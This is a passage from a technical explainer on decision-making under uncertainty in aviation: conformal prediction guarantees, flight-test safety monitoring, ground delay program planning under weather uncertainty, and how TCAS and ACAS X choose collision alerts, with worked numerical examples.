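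If the new flight is no different in kind from the 99 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval contains the new error if it takes one of the first 90 places, so the chance of coverage is 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that coverage is always at least 1 − α and, apart from ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

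The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of the 100 flights is equally likely. Independent flights under unchanging conditions meet this assumption. A December flight after 99 August flights does not, so a conformal interval calibrated in August could fail in December, just as Förster and Fricke's did.

### Average coverage and coverage for each situation

The 90% is an average in two senses. The first is over all the calibration records the airport might have collected. With one record of 99 independent flights, the long-run coverage usually falls between 83% and 95%, and the chance that it is below 90% is nearly one half. A record of 999 flights narrows the range to about 88% to 92%. An airport that wants more assurance from 99 flights can use the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, which gives about a 97% chance that the coverage is at least 90%.

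The second average is over situations. In the worked example, a set that contains only "no fog" every day has 94.7% coverage, even though it is wrong on all 53 foggy days in 1,000. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that applied researchers sometimes describe the guarantee as "personalized", although it does not apply to the individual case in front of the user.

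No method can guarantee coverage for each exact situation without assumptions about the data, according to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019). If humidity and wind vary continuously, the archive contains no evening exactly like tonight. A forecaster can get coverage within a few broad groups, such as winter and summer, by calibrating each one separately, but each group then needs its own calibration record.

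### Guaranteed miss rates for rare hazards

The groups can also be the outcomes, so that coverage is guaranteed for each class. *Distribution-free Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification* (2024) traces this version to Vovk in 2012. For a hazard, the developer calibrates an alarm on unsafe cases alone, and the alarm sounds whenever a new case resembles them closely enough. α is then the share of unsafe cases that the alarm misses.

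The number of unsafe cases on record limits how low a miss rate this method can guarantee. With N unsafe cases, the position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ must be no higher than N, so the miss rate α must be at least 1/(N + 1). If α is set lower, the alarm is always on. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate therefore requires at least 19 unsafe cases, a 1% rate requires 99, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999.

This guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration records. An alarm calibrated on 19 unsafe cases misses 5% of unsafe cases on average, but any one such alarm has a 14% chance of missing more than 10%. To be 95% certain that the miss rate is below 5%, the developer needs 59 unsafe cases for calibration.

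The guarantee does not limit false alarms. In the worked example, 8 of the 53 fogs (15%) come on days with a 1% forecast. An alarm that must catch 95% of fogs therefore has to sound every day, and the airline pays $500,000 for fuel. If the airline accepts a 20% miss rate, the alarm sounds on 200 days and the cost falls to $180,000.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, took their unsafe cases from simulation. Test pilots need to know when to abort aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only approximately. In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies rudder for one second in each direction. A run becomes unsafe when the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. Feldman and colleagues drew the aircraft's uncertain characteristics at random and repeated the manoeuvre until they had 50 unsafe runs, enough to guarantee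 a miss rate of 1/51, or about 2%.

Feldman and colleagues' monitor uses the last three readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead. It then compares the predicted state's distances to the nearest safe and nearest unsafe states on record, and sounds an alert if the unsafe one is close enough relative to the safe one. Fifty unsafe runs determine what counts as close enough. The researchers built the monitor ten times, each time from 50 new unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 simulated trajectories. For each limit they set, the average miss rate stayed below it.

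The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than a version without the prediction step and a version that used only the current acceleration. It did not beat a simpler rule that compared the predicted acceleration with the 0.5 g limit. That rule works only when engineers can express the limit as one number. Feldman and colleagues designed their method for limits that cannot be expressed that way, such as those that depend on structural loads.

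The guarantee holds for a real test flight only if the real aircraft is like a random draw from the simulated ones. That is a strong assumption for test flying, which is done to find out how the aircraft behaves. A quarter of a second is also a short time for a pilot to react.

The monitor also displays a number between 0 and 1, and the pilot aborts when it exceeds the chosen miss rate. A reading of 0.4 means that about 40% of the recorded unsafe runs looked no more dangerous than this one. The reading is easy to mistake for the probability that this run will become unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe runs are.

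### Acting on the worst case in the set

A dispatcher who wants the lowest average cost needs the probability of fog to apply the cost-loss rule. Others want a limit on how badly a decision can turn out. Suppose a ground team must reach the stand before the aircraft lands and can accept being late for one flight in ten. If the team aims for the earliest time in the prediction set for each flight, such as 14:18:40 for this one, it will be late for at most 10% of flights on average.

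The team is limiting its value-at-risk, a finance term for the loss that an action exceeds with a probability of at most α. Simeone proves two results for people who choose the action with the lowest value-at-risk. The first concerns the worst-case rule, under which the user picks the action whose worst outcome in the set is least bad. The true outcome is in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α, so the loss exceeds that worst case with a probability of at most α.

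The second result is that such a user loses nothing by having only a prediction set, provided it is the right one. The right set contains every outcome in which the action with the lowest value-at-risk has a loss no greater than that value. By the definition of value-at-risk, these outcomes have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so the set is valid, and the worst-case rule applied to it does equally well.

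Simeone's proofs assume that the coverage guarantee holds in each situation. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove a version of these results for coverage on average across situations, which conformal methods can provide, and give an algorithm that builds the sets from past data. The best set depends on the user's actions and losses, so a weather service cannot publish one set that is best for everyone. The best set can also change shape with the required coverage, so the best set for 95% coverage may not contain the best set for 90%.

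Value-at-risk ignores how bad the rare outcomes are. If the chance of fog is 1% and α = 5%, a dispatcher leaves the alternate fuel off whether meeting fog would cost $10,000 or $500 million, because fog lies outside the 95% of outcomes that value-at-risk considers. For users who care about severity, Simeone suggests conditional value-at-risk, the average result over the worst α of outcomes. Here fog makes up a fifth of the worst 5%, so if meeting it costs $10,000, the average loss over those outcomes without the fuel is $2,000. This exceeds the $500 cost of the fuel, so the dispatcher loads it.

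Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, keep the usual aim of a low average loss but assume that the user knows only the set and α. For each action, the highest average loss consistent with that knowledge is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if the loss outside is larger. The user picks the action for which this total is lowest.

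Suppose the set contains only "no fog". Without alternate fuel, the worst loss is $0 inside the set and $10,000 outside it, so the total is α × $10,000. With the fuel, the total is $500. The dispatcher should leave the fuel off only if α is below 5%, the airline's cost-loss ratio. With a 90% set (α = 10%), the total without fuel is $1,000, so the dispatcher should load the fuel even when the set excludes fog. A 90% set is useless to this airline because the dispatcher would load fuel every day, whatever the set contains.

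Wang and Dobriban also derive their rule for sets with coverage in each situation, then apply it to sets with only average coverage. In their tests on medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions, their rule made fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule, especially when errors outside the set had serious consequences.

### A set for a yes-or-no event

A yes-or-no event has only four possible prediction sets: "fog", "no fog", both and neither. Under the worst-case rule, the dispatcher loads fuel whenever the set includes fog, so the set works like a yes-or-no forecast.

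If a forecaster could guarantee coverage at each forecast probability separately, the set could leave out fog exactly when the probability of fog was α or less. The threshold for loading fuel would then be α, whatever the price of fuel. With α = 5%, all three operators in the earlier example would load fuel on the same 200 days, although their own thresholds are 0.5%, 5% and 30%. The set suits only an operator whose cost-loss ratio equals α.

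With average coverage, α is not the threshold for loading fuel. The misfit score is 1 minus the forecast probability of the outcome, so fog on a day with a 10% fog forecast scores 0.90. Calibration uses the worked example's 1,000 days. The dispatcher loads fuel unless the prediction set contains only "no fog".

| Coverage requested | Set on 1% days | Set on 10% days | Set on 60% days | Days with fuel | Total cost |
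|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no fog | no fog | neither | 50 | $255,000 |
| 95% | no fog | no fog | fog | 50 | $255,000 |
| 97% | no fog | no fog | both | 50 | $255,000 |
| 99% | no fog | both | both | 200 | $180,000 |
| 99.5% | both | both | both | 1,000 | $500,000 |

An airline that set α to its cost-loss ratio of 5% would get the same output as the point classifier and pay $75,000 more than necessary. A 95% set may be wrong on 50 days in 1,000. Leaving fog out on days with a 1% or 10% chance of it produces only 23 errors, and leaving "no fog" out on days with a 60% chance adds 20. The total is 43, so the method can reach 95% coverage without including fog on the 10% days. An α of 1% gives the right decisions here, but working that out requires already knowing the probabilities.

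The first row correctly includes empty sets because, on the 60% days, neither outcome is likely enough to pass a limit that the many easy days have made strict. A user could reasonably treat an empty set as a sign of an unusual day.

Hullman and colleagues explain that a prediction set is generally less useful for decisions than a calibrated probability because it does not show which of its members are more likely. Venn-Abers prediction is therefore the better choice for fog, since it produces probabilities.

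The case for prediction sets is stronger when there are many possible outcomes. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed to calibrate a full set of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of categories. A forecaster who divides visibility into 84 categories could not collect enough cases to calibrate all the probabilities, but 99 cases are enough to produce prediction sets with 90% average coverage.

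### Margins for runway images

Prediction sets also suit problems where the outcome is a position and the user needs a safety margin around it. Some experimental landing systems find the runway in a camera image, crop the image to a box around it and then look for the runway's corners inside the box. If the box cuts off part of the runway, the later steps may fail. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes.

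Zouzou and colleagues trained two small object-detection neural networks, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 synthetic runway images. The networks scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on test images by the standard measure, which accepts a box that overlaps the runway well enough. When the researchers accepted only boxes that also contained the whole runway, the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3.

The misfit score for each side of the box was how far the runway extended beyond it. Zouzou and colleagues set a total α of 30%, or 7.5% per side, and moved each side outwards by the ranked value. They tried one version with a fixed margin in pixels and another with a margin proportional to box size. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway 73.9% to 77.1% of the time, more than the required 70%, because dividing α among the four sides is cautious. The strict scores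 rose to between 52.7 and 56.9, and the standard scores fell to between 92.7 and 96.7.

A box that cuts off part of the runway a quarter of the time is not good enough for landing. A smaller α would help but would make the boxes larger, and the corners are harder to locate precisely in a larger crop. The 70% is also an average over all the test images. If the failures are concentrated at one airport or in poor light, an approach there could have almost no usable images.

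Valentin and colleagues assume, instead of using conformal prediction, that their network's errors in locating the runway's corners follow a bell curve, whose width the network predicts for each corner. On 1,261 validation images, the average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The predicted widths were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

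Their check against the runway's known shape adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. The four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation make up six unknowns. The system finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, then measures the remaining mismatch relative to the predicted widths.

To test the check, Valentin and colleagues moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output, imitating a common failure. The resulting mismatch was clearly separate from the mismatch in normal cases. The check is weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If all four corners shift together, a different aircraft position can fit them perfectly, and the system cannot detect the fault. A conformal margin is right at a known average rate, but it does not identify the images for which it is wrong.

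### Adaptive methods for changing conditions

Exchangeability fails whenever the weather, the traffic or the model changes. If users know how the conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new cases. Adaptive conformal methods work without this knowledge by adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using an ensemble's 5th-to-95th-percentile interval, with padding added to both ends. With a step size of η and a 90% coverage target, each miss adds 0.9η to the padding at each end and each hit removes 0.1η. If η is 0.5 °C, one miss adds 0.45 °C and nine hits together remove the same amount, so the padding is stable only when one forecast in ten misses.

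Adding up all the changes gives the guarantee. After T forecasts,

share of misses = α + (final padding − initial padding) / (ηT).

If the padding stays within bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the share of misses approaches α. The proof does not need exchangeability or any other assumption about how the weather behaves. A larger η makes the padding quicker to react but less stable.

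Asch and colleagues applied a version of this rule to three ensemble weather models: GenCast from Google DeepMind, NeuralGCM from Google Research and AIFS-ENS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They corrected near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation for 2022 to 2024, with a separate padding for every grid point, variable and lead time. The original five-day intervals were usually too narrow. After the correction, average coverage came within 1 percentage point of the 90% target within days, and within 0.1 points after about a month. The correction hardly changed the models' scores on a standard measure of overall forecast quality, so it did not reach this coverage by making the intervals needlessly wide.

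The results were weaker for extremes, which Asch and colleagues defined as values above the 95th percentile for the place and date. The original intervals covered these less often than ordinary weather. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures without reaching the target, and made little difference for extreme precipitation. The guarantee holds only on average over all days, so it does not apply to extremes alone. Correcting each grid point separately also loses the correlations between places, as other post-processing often does.

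Useless intervals can also meet a long-run coverage guarantee. A forecaster who gave an interval covering every possible temperature on nine days out of every ten, and an empty interval on the tenth, would have exactly 90% coverage. Adaptive methods therefore need a good underlying forecast and a check on the width of the intervals. They also learn slowly about rare events. If the airline in the worked example adapted its fog alarm only after foggy days, it would make about 19 adjustments a year.

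Air traffic demand changes with schedules and seasons, so it suits these methods. Simons (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used about two years of operational data from LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation. LVNL's existing system forecasts a single number of inbound flights. Simons trained a model to predict the uncertainty of that number and used it to form an interval that is wider when traffic is harder to predict. An adaptive conformal method then corrected the interval.

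Simons compared the new intervals with intervals based on the system's past error margins. The new ones were much narrower, had coverage closer to the target, and scored 25.1% better on a measure that adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. The adaptive correction kept coverage closer to 90% over time than a fixed one did, with slightly narrower intervals.

Traffic managers use demand forecasts to decide whether arrivals will exceed capacity and flights need to be delayed. For forecasts made 150 minutes ahead, Simons found probability thresholds that produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the single-number forecast. The analysis was retrospective, so it shows that such thresholds existed in the test data, but not that a traffic manager would have chosen them in advance.

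## Decisions that can wait or be revised

A traffic manager who receives a demand forecast 150 minutes ahead can act on it immediately or wait for the next one. Under the cost-loss rule, the manager acts when the probability exceeds C/L. The rule leaves out waiting because it compares acting now with never acting.

Suppose the dispatcher in the worked example is planning a flight early and will get a new fog forecast in two hours. Loading alternate fuel costs $500 now but $1,500 in two hours, because the fuel truck must come back and the flight will leave late. Meeting fog without the fuel still costs $10,000. The probability of fog is 10% now, and the dispatcher knows from past records that the next forecast will be 0% on 80% of such days and 50% on the other 20%.

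To find the expected cost of waiting, the dispatcher first works out what to do after the next forecast. If it is 0%, the dispatcher doesn't load the fuel and pays nothing. If it is 50%, flying without the fuel has an expected cost of $5,000, so the dispatcher pays $1,500 to load it. Waiting costs 0.2 × $1,500 = $300 on average, while loading now costs $500 and never loading costs $1,000 on average. The dispatcher should wait, even though 10% is twice the 5% threshold.

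Today's forecast of 10% has to equal the average of the possible next forecasts, here 0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 50%. A calibrated forecaster who expected the next forecasts to average 12% would already forecast 12%. But many sets of possible next forecasts average 10%, and they lead to different decisions.

| Next forecast | Average cost of waiting | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (chance 90%) or 100% (chance 10%) | $150 | wait |
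| 0% (chance 80%) or 50% (chance 20%) | $300 | wait |
| 2% (chance 80%) or 42% (chance 20%) | $460 | wait |
| 5% or 15% (chance 50% each) | $1,000 | load |
| 10% for certain | $1,000 | load |

Each cost in the table is the average, over the possible next forecasts p′, of the smaller of $1,500 and p′ × $10,000. If the next forecast will add no information, the threshold for loading now is still 5%. If it will be either 0% or 50%, the threshold rises to 16.7%, because a forecast of p today means a chance of 2p that the dispatcher will pay $1,500. If it will be either 0% or 100%, the threshold is 500/1,500, or 33%. This dispatcher therefore needs to know both the calibrated probability and how much the forecast is likely to change.

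Being able to undo an action favors acting early. If the dispatcher could load the fuel now and recover $300 by pumping it out after a 0% forecast, loading now would cost $500 − 0.8 × $300 = $260 on average, less than the average cost of waiting.

### Ground delay programs

Air traffic managers face this choice on a larger scale. When they expect an airport's capacity to fall, they can issue a ground delay program, which holds flights at their origin airports until there is room for them to land. An aircraft waiting at the gate with its engines off costs the airline much less than one circling near its destination. Provan and Cook, in *Quantifying the Benefit of Temporal Correlation in Probabilistic Weather Forecasts*, assume that circling costs three times as much.

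Managers have to plan a program at least two to three hours before arrivals would exceed capacity, and may need a weather forecast for 6 to 12 hours ahead to cover the whole event. Holding too many flights on the ground leaves landing slots unused, while holding too few makes aircraft queue in the air, where some may run low on fuel and divert. According to Provan and Cook, managers usually choose to hold too many.

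San Francisco is the standard case. Low cloud often forms over the bay on summer nights, and until it clears, controllers cannot land aircraft side by side on the airport's parallel runways, so the arrival rate falls from 60 flights an hour to 30. Suppose 60 flights are due between 9 and 10 a.m. and none in the hour after. Holding 30 of them on the ground for an hour costs 30 units. Letting them all fly costs nothing if the cloud has cleared and 3 × 30 = 90 units if it has not. By the cost-loss rule, managers should hold the 30 flights if the chance of cloud exceeds one third.

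A real program covers many hours, and a flight that managers delay out of one hour needs a slot in a later one. Planners therefore use capacity scenarios. Each scenario is a complete sequence of arrival capacities, such as 30 an hour until 10 a.m. and 60 an hour afterwards, with a probability attached. The static stochastic model chooses one plan at the start, the one with the lowest expected cost over all the scenarios. In units of one flight delayed by one 15-minute interval, that cost is

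Σ yₜ + q × Σ pₙ zₙₜ,

where yₜ is the number of flights that the plan holds on the ground from interval t to the next, pₙ is the probability of scenario n, zₙₜ is the number of flights that would have to circle at the end of interval t in that scenario, and q is the cost ratio of three. The ground delays are the same in every scenario because managers assign them before they know which one will occur. The circling depends on the scenario.

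*The Static Stochastic Ground Holding Problem with Aggregate Demands* shows that this kind of model can be solved efficiently as a linear program, even though the number of flights must be a whole number. The model uses only the number of flights, so airlines and managers can still decide among themselves which flight takes which slot.

### Why hourly probabilities are not enough

Suppose an airport can land 30 flights an hour, the schedule is full, and the forecast gives a 25% chance of closure in each of the next four hours. This forecast fits a line of thunderstorms that will certainly close the airport for one hour, equally likely to be any of the four. It also fits a blizzard that has a 25% chance of closing the airport for all four hours and will otherwise miss. The thunderstorms always put 30 flights behind schedule, while the blizzard puts either none or 120 behind. A computer that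 treats the hours as independent gives a four-hour closure a probability of 0.4%, but the correct probability is 0% for the thunderstorms and 25% for the blizzard. The same problem arises with fog at 40 airports, where the total depends on whether the events happen at the same time.

Provan and Cook measured how this mistake affects a plan's cost. They started with a set of capacity scenarios, treated their probabilities as true, and found the best plan. Next, they kept only the probability of each capacity in each interval, built every combination of capacities as though the intervals were independent, and found the best plan for those combinations. They then calculated the cost of both plans under the original scenarios.

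| Event | Extra cost of assuming independence | Error in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Low cloud at San Francisco, uncertain clearing time | 4.6% to 42% | too little ground delay |
| 30-minute halt to arrivals, uncertain timing | 9.7% and 14% | too much ground delay |
| Two-hour halving of capacity, 10% chance | 5.6% | too much ground delay |
| Two-hour halving of capacity, 50% or 75% chance | nearly 30% | too little ground delay |

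Under independence, the San Francisco cloud seems to come and go all morning, so a long spell of low capacity looks unlikely and the plan releases flights too early. The plan for the 30-minute halt is too cautious, because the independent version allows arrivals to stop for up to 135 minutes. No fixed safety margin could correct both errors. The events are invented, the forecasts are perfect by assumption, and the model leaves out diversions, so the percentages illustrate the size of the effect and do not estimate what the FAA would save. Managers who talk to a meteorologist already know whether to expect a short event or a long one. Automated tools are more exposed to these errors because they receive only the numbers.

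Forecasters can keep the correlation in two ways. At an airport like San Francisco, they can forecast when the cloud will clear, since each clearing time implies a sequence of capacities. Elsewhere, they can turn each member of a weather ensemble into its own capacity sequence before combining the members. Averaging the members into hourly probabilities first loses the correlation.

### Scenario trees and revised delays

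The static model fixes all the delays at the start, although managers can change a program as the weather develops. To plan for changes, they need to know when they will learn which scenario they are in, and a scenario tree adds this information. *Stochastic and Simulation-based Models for Setting Flow Rates* (2019) defines a branch point as the time when new information arrives and similar scenarios become distinct. In the dispatcher's example, the tree branches in two hours, when the forecast becomes 0% or 50%, and the 50% branch later divides into fog and no fog.

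A dynamic stochastic model assigns an action to every point in the tree. It must assign the same action to scenarios that managers cannot yet tell apart, because otherwise the plan would use information they do not have. Mukherjee and Hansen (2007), in *A Dynamic Stochastic Model for the Single Airport Ground Holding Problem*, found that revising delays helps most when managers hold flights strictly, when a program is likely to end early, and when bad weather removes a large share of the capacity.

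If the cost of ground delay rises in proportion to its length, their model releases long-haul flights at or near their scheduled times and uses short-haul flights to absorb any delay. A five-hour flight must leave five hours before its arrival slot, while a one-hour flight can wait for four more hours of forecasts. Traffic managers already exempt distant flights from many programs. Short-haul passengers bear most of the delay, but the model spreads it more evenly if long delays cost disproportionately more than short ones.

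Airlines find it hard to follow a plan that changes with every forecast, since they have to rearrange crews and gates each time. Wang, Estes and Richard (2026), in *Balancing adaptability and predictability*, therefore limit how often a plan may change. They built 62 test cases from flights into San Francisco, Newark and Chicago O'Hare on 1 July 2024, with airport capacity depending on whether the weather was good, marginal or poor. Allowing only one revision raised the cost by 2.35% on average compared with unlimited revision. The median increase was 1.02% and the largest was 16.4%. In 19 cases the cost did not rise.

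The timing of the revision matters more. Plans that could change once, at any time in response to the weather, cost 6.38% less on average than plans that could change once at times fixed in advance. Most of these results come from artificial weather, in which conditions had an even chance of changing at every second step. Wang and colleagues found larger gains when the weather was more volatile, so an airport with steadier weather would gain less from any revision.

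### The San Francisco fog studies

In *Ground delay program planning under uncertainty in airport capacity*, Mukherjee, Hansen and Grabbe (2012) applied an algorithm that revises delays to flights bound for San Francisco. They took the distribution of clearing times from past observations and updated it with each day's forecast. They estimated that the algorithm could cut delays by up to 25%.

An earlier conference version, *Ground Delay Program Planning Under Uncertainty in Airport Capacity* (2009), used observations from 387 days and estimated a possible saving of up to 20%. It found that using the forecasts reduced expected delay by about 7% compared with using the historical distribution alone. Most of the estimated saving therefore seems to come from planning for a range of clearing times and revising the plan, not from the daily forecast.

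Both figures come from calculations on past data. *An Operational Evaluation of the Ground Delay Program Parameters Selection Model (GPSM)* (Shisler, Provan and colleagues, 2013) reports on the FAA's trial of a similar tool in service. Since 2004, managers had been able to see an automated forecast of the clearing time and its uncertainty, but their programs had not measurably improved. The new tool used that forecast's errors since 1997 to calculate a probability for each clearing time. It then compared many possible programs and recommended the start time, end time and arrival rate with the lowest expected cost, subject to limits on risk.

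In 2011 the tool ran alongside the managers without influencing them. Over 47 days, its initial programs would have assigned 20% less ground delay than the real ones, without more circling. Flights would have actually served only 8% less delay, because managers cancel a program when the cloud clears early, letting many held flights leave. The tool would have revised the program on 32 of the 47 days, at about 8 a.m. local time, when visible-light satellite pictures improve the forecast. The managers made only 8 revisions, only one of which moved the end of a program earlier.

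In 2012 the managers could use the recommendations. They followed the initial one closely on 11 of the 30 suitable days, and on those days they initially assigned 20% less delay than on the other 19. With perfect foresight, the required delay would have been about the same in both groups, so the 11 days were not simply easier. But 30 days is a small sample, and the managers chose which recommendations to follow. They gave little weight to the recommended revisions, so the trial gives some evidence that the recommendations can improve initial plans but hardly tests the value of revising them.

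### Planning for a wrong capacity forecast

All these plans rely on the scenario probabilities, which may be wrong. Distributionally robust optimisation protects against this by choosing the plan that has the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution within a set distance of the forecast. The distance measures how much probability moves and how far. For example, moving a 10% probability from 60 arrivals to 30 gives a distance of 0.1 × 30 = 3. A distance limit of zero gives the ordinary stochastic plan, and a larger limit gives a more cautious one.

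Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, tested the method on the 30 main US airports. Their neural networks predicted a probability for every possible capacity in each 15-minute period over 12 hours. The networks were badly overconfident. At most airports, their 90% prediction intervals contained the true capacity only 45% to 75% of the time.

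Wu and colleagues planned ground delays for six days in 2019, chosen because the predictions had been too optimistic. They then artificially reduced the predicted capacities and compared the costs of the robust and stochastic plans.

| Reduction in capacity | Saving from the robust plan over the six days |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.1% to 0.8% |
| 20% | 3.4% to 5.7% |
| 30% | 7.3% to 10.9% |
| 40% | 9.0% to 14.2% |
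| 50% | 10.0% to 15.6% |

The largest saving, 15.6%, therefore requires every airport to have half the predicted capacity. Each saving also depends on using the distance limit that turned out best for that day and capacity reduction, which a manager would have to guess in advance. When the predictions were right, the protection from a higher limit raised the expected cost.

The robust plan cost about 40% to 46% less than a plan without probabilities, but the latter assumed the best possible capacity all day, which no cautious manager would do. The scenarios treat successive periods and different airports as independent, so they contain the error that Provan and Cook measured. Better calibrated predictions that included correlation over time would reduce the need for protection.

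### How TCAS decides to alert

Collision avoidance systems have to decide again every second whether to alert the pilot or wait a little longer. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision threatens, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as to climb or descend at a certain rate. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its logic in simplified form:

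1. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time to the closest approach and the distance between the aircraft at that point.
2. If both are small enough, it issues an alert.
3. To choose between up and down, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds, and takes the direction that leaves more vertical separation.
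4. It then picks the gentlest advisory in that direction that leaves the required separation, which is 400 feet in their example.

Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots obey. But TCAS uses a single predicted path at each step, and it can fail when the aircraft do something else. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) gives the example of the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow this.

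Engineers later added a rule for that situation. TCAS has many such rules, and *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes its logic as difficult to modify. That became a problem as traffic grew denser and TCAS started to issue many unnecessary alerts.

### How ACAS X decides

The FAA funded a successor, ACAS X, whose designers replaced the rules with a table of expected costs. For advisories to climb or descend, the table has an entry for each combination of the two aircraft's difference in height, the vertical speed of each, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the advisory already in force.

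The designers need a motion model and a set of penalties to fill in the table. The motion model gives the probability of each situation one step later. In this model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and the pilot takes a random time to respond to an advisory. The penalty is very large for a near collision and small for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

A simplified encounter with invented numbers shows how a computer fills the table by working backwards. Height is divided into blocks. In each step, the other aircraft has a 25% chance of moving up one block, a 25% chance of moving down one block, and a 50% chance of staying level. An advisory moves the pilot's own aircraft two blocks up or down in one step and carries a penalty of 100. If both aircraft are in the same block when their paths cross, the penalty is 10,000.

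The computer starts one step before the paths cross.

| Position of the other aircraft | Expected cost with no advisory | Cost of the better advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Same block | 5,000 | 100 |
| One block above or below | 2,500 | 100 |
| Two or more blocks away | 0 | 100 |

The best choice is an advisory in the first two rows and none in the third. The computer stores the lowest costs (100, 100 and 0) and moves back one step.

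Suppose the aircraft are in the same block with two steps to go. If the system does nothing, the other aircraft will be at most one block away at the next step, so waiting will cost 100 in every case. An advisory now costs 100, plus a 25% chance of another 100 if the other aircraft drifts to within one block and makes a second advisory necessary. The expected total is 125, so it is better to wait. The computer repeats the calculation for every height at this step, then for the step before, and so on back to the start of the encounter.

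This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible sequence of moves without listing them, because the stored costs already summarise what can happen later. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that a realistic version may need 10 million situations, and that in 2012 a desktop computer could solve it in about 10 minutes. The resulting table was about 300 megabytes.

In flight, the sensors do not give the exact situation, so ACAS X keeps a list of possible situations with their probabilities. Once a second, it averages each action's cost over the list and chooses the action with the lowest average. In the toy encounter with one step to go, suppose there is a 70% probability that the other aircraft is in the same block, 25% that it is one block above and 5% that it is one block below. Climbing has a cost of 2,600 if the other aircraft is above, because the climb could then lead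 into its path, and 100 otherwise. The average cost is 725 for climbing, 225 for descending and 4,250 for doing nothing, so ACAS X would issue an advisory to descend. A system that used only the most likely position would rate climbing and descending equally.

The table assumes that positions are known exactly, so the calculation treats the present uncertainty as if it would disappear after one step. The calculation may therefore overstate how much waiting would reveal.

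### Why the best policy may delay an alert

In the toy encounter, two aircraft in the same block with two steps to go have a 37.5% chance of colliding if no one ever acts. An advisory has 1% of the cost of a collision, so the cost-loss rule would call for an alert. Waiting is still better, because an advisory one step later works just as well and may prove unnecessary. At that later step, a 25% chance of collision justifies the alert. The dispatcher waits at a 10% chance of fog for the same reason.

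Katz and colleagues find a similar region in a simplified three-action version of the real calculation. When two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height and are still some way apart, the best policy is to wait until it is clear whether the other aircraft will end up above or below. An early advisory might send the pilot in the wrong direction and then have to be reversed. The best policy also gives no advisory when a collision is seconds away and neither climbing nor descending can prevent it.

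The pilot receives a category of advisory and sees none of these costs or probabilities. ACAS Xa, the version that replaces TCAS in large aircraft, chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS and, according to the ATM Master Plan, the European plan for modernising air traffic management, uses the same alerts and display. A European Union regulation published on 18 February 2025 (EUR-Lex, 2025) allows aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms or with more than 19 passenger seats to carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The computer's choice takes many possible futures into account, and no single probability threshold could reproduce it, because the level of risk that triggers an alert changes with the time left and the advisory already in force.

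### The assumed motion model and the tuned costs

An advisory from the table is only as good as the motion model. In the toy encounter, the pilot always obeyed at once. If the pilot instead fails to respond in 10% of steps, then with two steps to go and both aircraft in the same block, waiting has an expected cost of 475 and an immediate advisory has an expected cost of 226, so the best choice switches from waiting to alerting. Early versions of the real calculation assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that safety can suffer when pilots deviate from this.

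Collisions are too rare to show whether the model is right. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transports at about one in every 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore simulate encounters using separate models of how aircraft behave near each other. For ACAS X, they used models based on nine months of radar records covering much of the continental United States. There may be too few records for new kinds of aircraft, in which case engineers have to rely on expert judgment.

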